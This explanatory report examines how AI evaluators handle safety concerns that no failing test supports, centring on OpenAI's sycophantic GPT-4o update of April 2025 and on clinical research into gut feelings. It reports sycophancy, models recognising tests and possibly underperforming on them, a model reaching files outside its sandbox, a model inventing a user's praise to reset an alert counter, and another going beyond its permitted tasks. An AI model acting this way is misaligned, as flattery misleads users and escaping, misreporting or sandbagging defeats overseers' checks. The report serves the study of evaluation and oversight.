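# Safety concerns without a failing test: how AI evaluators record and escalate dissent before a launch

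## What safety tests before a launch can miss

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and outside specialists test it and report their findings to the people who decide on the release. These evaluators sometimes still believe something is wrong after the model has passed every test. They have a reason to worry but no failing result to cite, and the company's good results don't prove that the model is safe. What happens to the concern depends on how much weight it deserves, how the evaluator writes it down, who has to answer it, and where the evaluator can turn if nobody does.

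CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit AI systems for the companies that make them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### From the first test to the launch decision

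OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that an update to ChatGPT went through in the spring of 2025. In offline evaluations, the company measured the model's performance on large sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In-house experts who knew the company's written rules for model behaviour well also spent a good deal of time using the model, in sessions informally called "vibe checks", and judged it by experience rather than by a score. Some of the safety evaluations were blocking, which means that a model that fails them does not ship. These dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user; OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. For its most capable models, the company added tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and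 red teaming, in which people attack a model to make it misbehave. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, and the company looked at their ratings and usage patterns.

Testing before launch has since become more extensive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, describes a new blocking evaluation that takes place before the company's own staff may use a model. It tests alignment, which is roughly whether the model stays within what people have authorised it to do. OpenAI also ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that panels of experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan weapons with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to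 4. The experts sometimes disagreed. Two chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0.

AI companies do most of this testing themselves, including Anthropic by its own account, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026. Outsiders also contribute. OpenAI said in August 2026 that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra, and in November it named staff of four outside organisations as "embedded assessors", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

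Outside testers supply evidence and advice, but the company decides. In the launch review, it weighs test results and objections, then approves, delays or refuses the release. An advisory body, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, may advise the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. Companies settle part of this decision in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. It found that nine defined thresholds of dangerous capability and nine named conditions under which they would halt a deployment.

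### Failing results and unproven concerns

A failing result is a reproducible test outcome that doesn't meet a standard set in advance. In tests of dangerous abilities, the standard is a ceiling, so a high score is the bad outcome. For example, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The scores and the threshold were both written down, so nobody had to argue from intuition. Anthropic applied the safeguards it uses for models that might help someone make a known biological weapon.

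An unproven concern is a safety concern that someone holds in good faith but that no failing test result yet supports. Good faith here means reasonably believing, though not necessarily with certainty, that the concern is true or needs attention.

Safety tests most obviously miss problems in areas that few or no tests cover. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its automated audit of model behaviour had thin coverage of scenarios with several AI agents and of very long tasks. An evaluator who expects trouble in those settings has little evidence to present, because hardly anyone has tested them. There is reason to take such a concern seriously, since Anthropic also reported that outside evaluators caught its recent incidents in cybersecurity testing and its internal evaluations did not.

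Passes on other tests are weak evidence about a gap of this kind, and a little arithmetic shows how weak. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the model has a certain fault, and *d* the chance that a test would catch the fault if it were there. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance of the fault after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose *p*, the chance that the fault is present, is 10 per cent. A clean result from a test that catches the fault nine times in ten lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If the test would catch it only one time in twenty, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9.5 per cent. If the test looks for something else and cannot catch the fault (*d* is zero), the chance stays at 10 per cent, even after fifty more tests of that kind.

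Broad test suites can provide some evidence about situations they don't cover. Faults may share a cause, so a model that behaves well in hundreds of varied scenarios is probably more likely to behave well in the next one. But how far good behaviour carries over from tested settings to untested ones is a judgement, and it is often what the evaluator and the company disagree about. The choice of what to test also depends on which risks the company has thought of. In METR's comparison, OpenAI's policy for severe risks covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a fault outside those categories had to turn up in some other part of the process.

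A test can also cover the right area but measure the wrong thing, which specialists call a problem of construct validity. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* relays an example from a research post that Anthropic published in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, even though it would fail a person in crisis who needed support. One of Anthropic's own biology tests has the same problem. It checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order, but the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and pass some that would not yield a working virus. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

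### When the model may recognise the test

The most discussed doubt about the validity of safety tests in 2025 and 2026 concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, while safety researchers were testing it, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes two ways this could distort results. On a test of dangerous abilities, the model might underperform if a high score would bring scrutiny or retraining. On a test of its tendencies, it might appear more honest or cooperative than it would be with real users. Both distortions make the model look safer than it is. A model may also look less safe than it is, if it behaves badly in a simulation because it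 detects that nothing there has consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, showed them to twelve models, and asked each model a handful of questions about where a transcript came from. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model always did best. However, the transcripts of real use came from public sources that may not resemble any company's actual traffic, and a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question on its own.

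A model's recognition of a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research described an experiment on a model's written reasoning. Covert behaviour became more frequent when the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, and less frequent when they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them. The effect was clear but partial, and the team could only guess at why. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model behaves much the same whether or not it says it is being tested. The same paper cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

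A model's written reasoning may not show that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could tell test prompts from deployment prompts by reading the internal activity of all six models they studied. When Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.1, it also found awareness of testing that the model had not put into words. These methods require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

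An evaluator who suspects that a model did well only because it recognised the test will struggle to prove it before a launch. Direct proof would compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in real use, and there is little or no real use yet. *A Calibrated Instrument* recounts that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment at all because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because of evaluation awareness. Its reviewers knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and they suspected that there was more. They would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major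 incident, which is evidence that a launch review does not have.

### Odd behaviour, unease and haste

Some concerns begin with a single strange event. In one of thousands of trials run by one of Anthropic's partners, Fable 5.1 submitted code to a compiler and used it to retrieve files from outside its sandbox, the closed environment where the test ran. The partner searched its older records and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing, which made the event look more like a pattern. Often no second case turns up. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught Fable 5.1 misreporting during a task where it had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

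When a behaviour is rare, failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that it won't happen again. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, 3,000 trials will miss the fault about three times in four, yet at a million conversations a day the fault will occur about 100 times daily. As a rule of thumb, if *n* trials show no fault, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. This rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations, and calls this an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

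An expert may sense that something is wrong with a model without having a specific incident to report. Some of OpenAI's testers said that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off in its behaviour. Such a sense can rest on real skill. When Anthropic's red teamers worked on biology with Mythos 5.1, the model gave yield and dose figures that proved to be guesses, and the people who caught such errors tended to be those who knew how to challenge its advice. But until the expert can name the fault, nobody can write a test for it.

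Other worries concern the testing process rather than the model. Testers may have had too little time or worked on a different version from the one being released, or nobody may have followed up a surprising score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, includes a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". For the next version, Opus 4.7, the company had another of its models review a draft of the alignment assessment. According to a summary by the website All Things How, that review noted time pressure and open questions about evaluation awareness, and Anthropic broadly agreed. A worry about the process can be correct even if the model turns out to be fine. It reduces confidence in the tests the model passed, and in the arithmetic above, haste lowers *d*.

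### Dissent, escalation and whistleblowing

An evaluator with an unproven concern can respond in several ways, which people tend to confuse. For example, she may think there were too few tests of very long tasks. If she writes this in the review document before the launch, she has dissented, because she took part in the work and has stated her disagreement with a safety judgement. She is writing for the people making the decision and for whoever reads the record later. She wants them to consider the point, and she does not have to ask anyone to overrule a colleague.

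If the test lead replies that the coverage is adequate, the evaluator can escalate her concern by asking the lead's superior for an answer or a decision. Raising the concern with the lead and escalating it are both ordinary work. Company policy and her employment contract mostly govern these steps, and both would happen often on a well-run team.

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger outside the normal line of management, either internally, such as to a hotline or board member, or externally, such as to a regulator. It is meant to reach someone independent of the managers concerned. Laws give whistleblowers special protections, with conditions on who reports, to whom and about what. The evaluator's own label for her report does not settle whether the law protects her. A statute may protect an internal report that she considered ordinary escalation, and a law that covers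 a report to a regulator may not cover the same report to a newspaper.

Employees have also raised concerns through the press. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relays a November 2026 Axios report, which cited more than two dozen sources, that staff at the two companies had warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release safely. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* mentions discussions inside the companies about whether to make the most capable models public at all.

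OpenAI's embedded assessors have some, but not all, of the access that employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help assessors find their blind spots, but that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance. If one of those employees initiates contact with Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee cannot raise a doubt with Apollo in confidence.

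## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although it felt slightly off to some of the company's testers. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval for its own sake, often through flattery or agreement rather than better answers. The update is the best documented case of an unproven concern at an AI company. OpenAI published a long account on 2 May, and New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so readers can compare two versions of the decision.

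### What changed in training

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. For each one, engineers tested several small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The signals can cover accuracy, safety, compliance with the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour) and whether users like the response. The relative weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

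The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

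The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) links GPT-4o's sycophancy to a shift from professional ratings to user feedback. According to passages that the blogger ziyunli copied out, GPT-4o had learned from comparisons in which users picked the better of two responses. Engineers kept using such signals in later updates, although some staff had already warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

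### Good results and a vague warning

In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how the company chose the version it released. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. The winner was a version known internally as HH, which four employees said did best on both users' preferences and how often they returned each day.

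OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's written standard, the Model Spec, already had a rule against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time.

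Expert testers then tried the model by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI reported that some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI has not said how many testers had doubts, how strong those doubts were, or whether anyone asked for a delay.

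This warning was hard to act on, partly because OpenAI meant these updates to change ChatGPT's personality. A tester who reports a new tone may have found a fault or may just have noticed the intended change. A complaint about tone also sounds like a matter of taste, which a company can reasonably ask its users about, and in this case users liked the new version.

If the complaint had been about sycophancy, the users' approval would not have answered it, because people often like flattery. Approval could even have made the fault more likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an update is sycophantic, and that users prefer the new version 80 per cent of the time if it is and 50 per cent of the time if it isn't. Once users have preferred it, the chance that it is sycophantic becomes

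$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.5}\approx 0.15$$

The figures are invented, but the chance rises whenever users are more likely to prefer a sycophantic version than a sound one. OpenAI's A/B tests also shared a problem with the model's training, since both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will probably do well in a test that counts them, whatever its other flaws.

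The complaint that the model was "slightly off" didn't suggest a test the reviewers could run. If a tester had reported that the model praised bad ideas, the reviewers could have given a hundred bad ideas to the old and new versions and counted how often each one praised them. They could also have pointed to the rule in the Model Spec.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI began with more specific evidence. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, asked the company's language model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees then argued over whether Replika, an app for creating AI companions, should be allowed to use the technology. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say that Krueger's findings were the reason.

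In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model.

### The rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025) collected more worrying examples. In one, the model applauded text written to sound like a person in a schizophrenic delusion.

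By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

HH was therefore in general use for less than a week, which limits how much harm anyone can attribute to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but those cases were not confined to HH. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that in early 2026, shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing. Those lawsuits also concern ChatGPT's behaviour more broadly, so they don't show what this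 one update did.

### Where the accounts differ

The New York Times reported a more definite complaint from the testers. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check, and one member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

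The article doesn't date the Slack channel, but it mentions the channel before the launch decision. If events happened in that order, some testers had named the fault before the release. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but both could be true if staff discussed sycophancy in Slack without reporting it as a test finding. In that case, the people who approved the launch may have seen only a vague version of a concern that colleagues had already described more clearly, though the public evidence doesn't show what they were told.

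The two accounts also explain the launch differently. OpenAI wrote that users had liked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. A company spokesperson told them that OpenAI looks at whether users return because that shows the product is useful. But the return rate also matters commercially, and a chatbot that pushes people too much to keep talking could raise it.

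OpenAI said the rollback had returned users to a version with more balanced responses. But that version, called GG internally, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already criticised it by implication. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes his post that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

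Later retellings made the testers' warning stronger than the evidence supports. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* states that Model Behavior "warned against the release". In the New York Times account, the team said that HH felt off and explained why, but nobody reports that the team asked OpenAI to stop the launch. It is therefore unclear whether the testers dissented from the decision or only reported an impression and left others to interpret it.

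### OpenAI's promise and its record since

OpenAI concluded that launching the update had been "the wrong call". It wrote that the testers had noticed something its other evaluations had missed, and that it should have paid closer attention to them. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests and similar metrics looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, add sycophancy tests to the process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

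OpenAI's promise to block launches is hard for outsiders to check because the company did not say how many testers would have to object, how serious their doubts would have to be, or who would decide. If it launched another model over testers' objections, it could say it had considered the objections and found them too weak.

The promise of new tests was more concrete, and OpenAI appears to have kept it. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, from August 2025, reports less sycophancy than in earlier models. By the company's own measurements, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of prompts. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. OpenAI had not measured sycophancy directly in its trials with real users in April. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*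 introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, which its researchers had been studying before the GPT-4o update.

In September 2026 OpenAI also blocked a launch over a model's behaviour, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. The model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, but according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the company did not think these gains were enough. The decision fits OpenAI's promise to treat behaviour as a reason not to launch. But OpenAI had internal test results against Astra, so the decision doesn't show what the company would do if the metrics were good and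 only the testers were uneasy.

There is no clear public example of OpenAI holding back a model for that reason. This is only weak evidence that the company broke its promise, since it could delay an update by two weeks without telling anyone.

Commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that, the same month, Altman announced a version of ChatGPT whose personality could be more like the one people had liked in GPT-4o. In December, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had mitigated the worst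 effects of training on such signals.

None of this broke the promise, which covered launch decisions, not growth targets or training data. But the more a company trains its models on users' approval, the less it can rely on that approval to judge whether an update is sound, and the more it needs another check.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Many people concluded that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks. Franzen asked why a company would have expert testers at all if it didn't give their judgement more weight than the crowd's.

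This lesson rests on a case that became famous because the testers' warning proved right. If the update had turned out fine despite their unease, OpenAI would have had little reason to write about it, and such false alarms may be common. The newsletter Interconnects observes that weird models come up often in AI development, that it can be very hard to identify what is off about them, and that people can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. The testers' unease about the April update would have been weak evidence if they had felt the same about all five major updates to GPT-4o, but would have deserved much more attention if they had felt it only about that one. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raised such doubts, so it is hard to decide how much weight to give them.

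Altman thought the March update was too sycophantic as well, but the public accounts don't mention what the testers thought of it. If they objected to it, OpenAI had a second warning before April. If they didn't, the vibe check missed the same kind of fault a month earlier.

A vague warning is also easier to vindicate than a precise one. If the April update had turned out to be careless with facts or rude to users, people could have said that the testers sensed that too. OpenAI wrote that the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important", but only after it knew what the fault was. The details in the New York Times account suggest the match was more than luck, but they also come from employees looking back.

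Another possible lesson is that OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test. HH might well have failed a good one, and then nobody would have had to weigh a tester's feeling against a metric. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's main takeaway was its urgent need for such tests. Such tests would help with sycophancy, but the next unfamiliar fault may again show up first as a tester's sense that something is wrong.

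Legal action may bring out more evidence about the April decision. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company in October, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these allegations. If the cases go ahead, OpenAI may have to disclose what its testers wrote about HH, and perhaps about the updates that caused no trouble.

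## How much weight an expert's unease deserves

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to trust experts' hunches. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgements went wrong, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements were often very good. When the two worked together to find out where they differed, they were surprised to agree on most points. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Its conditions also apply to a tester who thinks a model is "off" but can't say why, though the paper doesn't discuss AI.

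### When a hunch is worth trusting

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as a form of recognition. The expert notices a cue, which brings back a memory that supplies an answer. The expert may not know what the cue was. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough that certain cues go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

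Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that skill could not have helped, because long-term political events are too complex to predict.

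An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Feedback from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People also become overconfident when they have a lot of weak evidence that all points the same way. A tester who has seen thirty slightly odd replies to thirty similar prompts may be overconfident in this way, so launch reviewers shouldn't give her warning extra weight merely because she sounds certain.

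Model testing only partly meets the two conditions. A tester sees the reply to a prompt within seconds, and after thousands of conversations she has a good sense of how such models usually behave. But she gets little feedback on whether a model will do harm after its release. A model gets only a few major updates a year, and any harm from one may appear months later and have several causes. If the company repairs or withholds a model because of her warning, she never learns whether it would have hurt anyone. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. In model testing, new training methods may change which cues matter.

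Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, testers could make a different mistake and conclude that the signs they had worried about were harmless.

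Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. An AI tester may likewise be good at noticing that a model's behaviour is unusual and poor at predicting its consequences. When GPT-4o's testers said that the April 2025 update felt slightly off, they were reporting something unusual, which is the kind of judgement their experience best supports, so they deserved more trust than if they had predicted lawsuits.

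Research on human judgement gives some support for relying on scores alone, as a company might prefer to do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with predictions made by formula. The formula did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. But formulas need a reliable measure of success, a body of similar past cases and conditions that don't change much. An AI company can't meet these requirements for a fault nobody has seen before.

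### Doctors' gut feelings and nurses' worry

Medical researchers have measured how often unexplained unease turns out to be right. In 2004, doctors in Flanders saw children with acute illnesses and recorded whether each illness looked serious from the history and examination. They separately recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. They made both records at the end of the consultation, before any further test results arrived. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed 3,890 of these cases, including 21 children who went into hospital with a serious infection.

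The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of those children later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six, and about 44 children who turned out not to have a serious infection. A gut feeling was therefore about 25 times as common among the children with a serious infection as among the others, a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Even so, only 2 of the 46 gut feelings, or about 4 per cent, were right, because serious infections were rare.

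This study closely resembles the case of a model that has passed its tests, since the formal assessment was reassuring but the expert was still uneasy. But the result is imprecise because it depends on six missed cases, and the true likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82. Senior doctors reported such feelings less often than junior doctors, and their feelings were no more accurate.

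A larger study in England, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), had a less favourable result. The researchers followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections after 518 doctors and nurse practitioners had examined them. The clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20 per cent of cases. They prescribed antibiotics to 82 per cent of these children, compared with 26 per cent of the rest.

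Children who had prompted a gut feeling were more than twice as likely to go into hospital within 30 days. But this difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors, including wheezing and visible effort in breathing. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.11 (margin of error 0.65 to 1.89), where 1 means no difference. The clinicians had probably been reacting to signs that were already on the form. Turnbull and colleagues also found no clear link with hospital admission among the 242 children whose illness had seemed mild despite the gut feeling, a group more like the one in Flanders. They say treatment may have hidden a real effect by keeping some children out of hospital, though they think this is unlikely to explain much.

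A smaller study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, also found that gut feelings had limited value for children with fever, especially when they came from trainee doctors. The doctors' sense of reassurance was more useful because it helped predict that a child had no serious bacterial infection. This is a reason to ask AI testers both whether a model worries them and whether it seems fine.

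The evidence on nurses' worry is more favourable. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses in four hospital units to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. They collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift). On an average day, a patient had a 0.15 per cent chance of needing intensive care. The chance rose to 2.6 per cent after a score of 3 or 4, and to 5.8 per cent after a 4. The likelihood ratios were about 18 and 40.

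The nurses also identified 492 occasions on which a patient might be getting worse. Reviewers who didn't know the scores agreed in 77 per cent of these cases. The nurses' accuracy therefore depends heavily on what counts as being right. They were right about three times in four about whether a doctor should have come to look at the patient, but even their highest score was wrong more than nine times in ten as a prediction that the patient would need intensive care within a day. The nurses may also have influenced the outcome, because they almost always called a clinician when they were very worried, and such a call can lead to a transfer.

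Nurses sometimes worry about a patient before any vital signs change, according to the systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. The review sorted 37 signs behind that worry into ten groups, although most of its evidence came from looking back at patients already known to have deteriorated. Once researchers have named such signs, they can test them. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, studied 4,581 patients for whom staff had called an emergency team. Eight simple observations, such as cold skin and laboured breathing, predicted death within 24 hours better than a standard score that relies mainly on vital signs (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.70). However, the researchers fitted and evaluated their model on the same patients, all from one hospital, so it may do worse elsewhere.

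### From patients to models

None of these likelihood ratios applies directly to AI testers. A children's doctor sees many patients a week, and hospital records show which of them became seriously ill. An AI company launches far fewer models, and people can disagree for years about whether one was defective. Children's bodies work much the same way from year to year, while each new model may fail in a new way. A false alarm about a child usually leads to a further examination or a trip to hospital, but a false alarm about a model could delay a product for millions of people. Missing a fault in a model could also harm far more people than missing one diagnosis.

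Knowing what is normal probably matters in AI evaluation too. In the Flemish study, one of the strongest influences on doctors' gut feelings was a parent saying that the illness was different from any the child had had before. People who have used the previous version of a model every day for months may have similar knowledge. But a company usually wants a new version to behave differently in some ways, whereas parents don't expect their child to have changed.

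The English study also suggests a way to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A tester's unease adds little if it comes from a poor score that the launch review has already considered, but it may add a lot if it comes from conversations unlike any in the tests. Reviewers therefore need to ask what the tester did and saw, even when she can't explain what troubled her.

### What one warning adds

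A worked example shows how a company might combine a tester's warning with what it already believes. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that 2 per cent of models that pass their tests still have a serious defect. An experienced tester flags 40 per cent of the defective models and 8 per cent of the sound ones. Her flag has a likelihood ratio of 5, much lower than the 25 in the Flemish study. After she flags a model, the chance that it is defective is

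$$\frac{0.02\times 0.40}{0.02\times 0.40+0.98\times 0.08}\approx 0.09$$

Suppose she reviews 10,000 models, of which 200 are defective and 9,800 are sound. She flags 80 of the defective models and 784 of the sound ones, so only 80 of her 864 flags are right, or about 9 per cent. The model she flagged is probably fine, but it is more than four times as likely to be defective as it was before she flagged it. If she doesn't flag a model, the chance that it is defective falls only slightly, from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

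The share of sound models she flags, 8 per cent, matters as much as the share of faulty ones she flags, 40 per cent. If she flagged 40 per cent of both, her warning would leave the chance that the model is faulty at 2 per cent, even if she had spotted every famous failure of recent years.

If a second, equally skilled tester also flags the model, and the two judgements are fully independent, the chance of a defect rises to about 34 per cent. Among the 10,000 models, both testers would flag 32 defective ones and about 63 sound ones.

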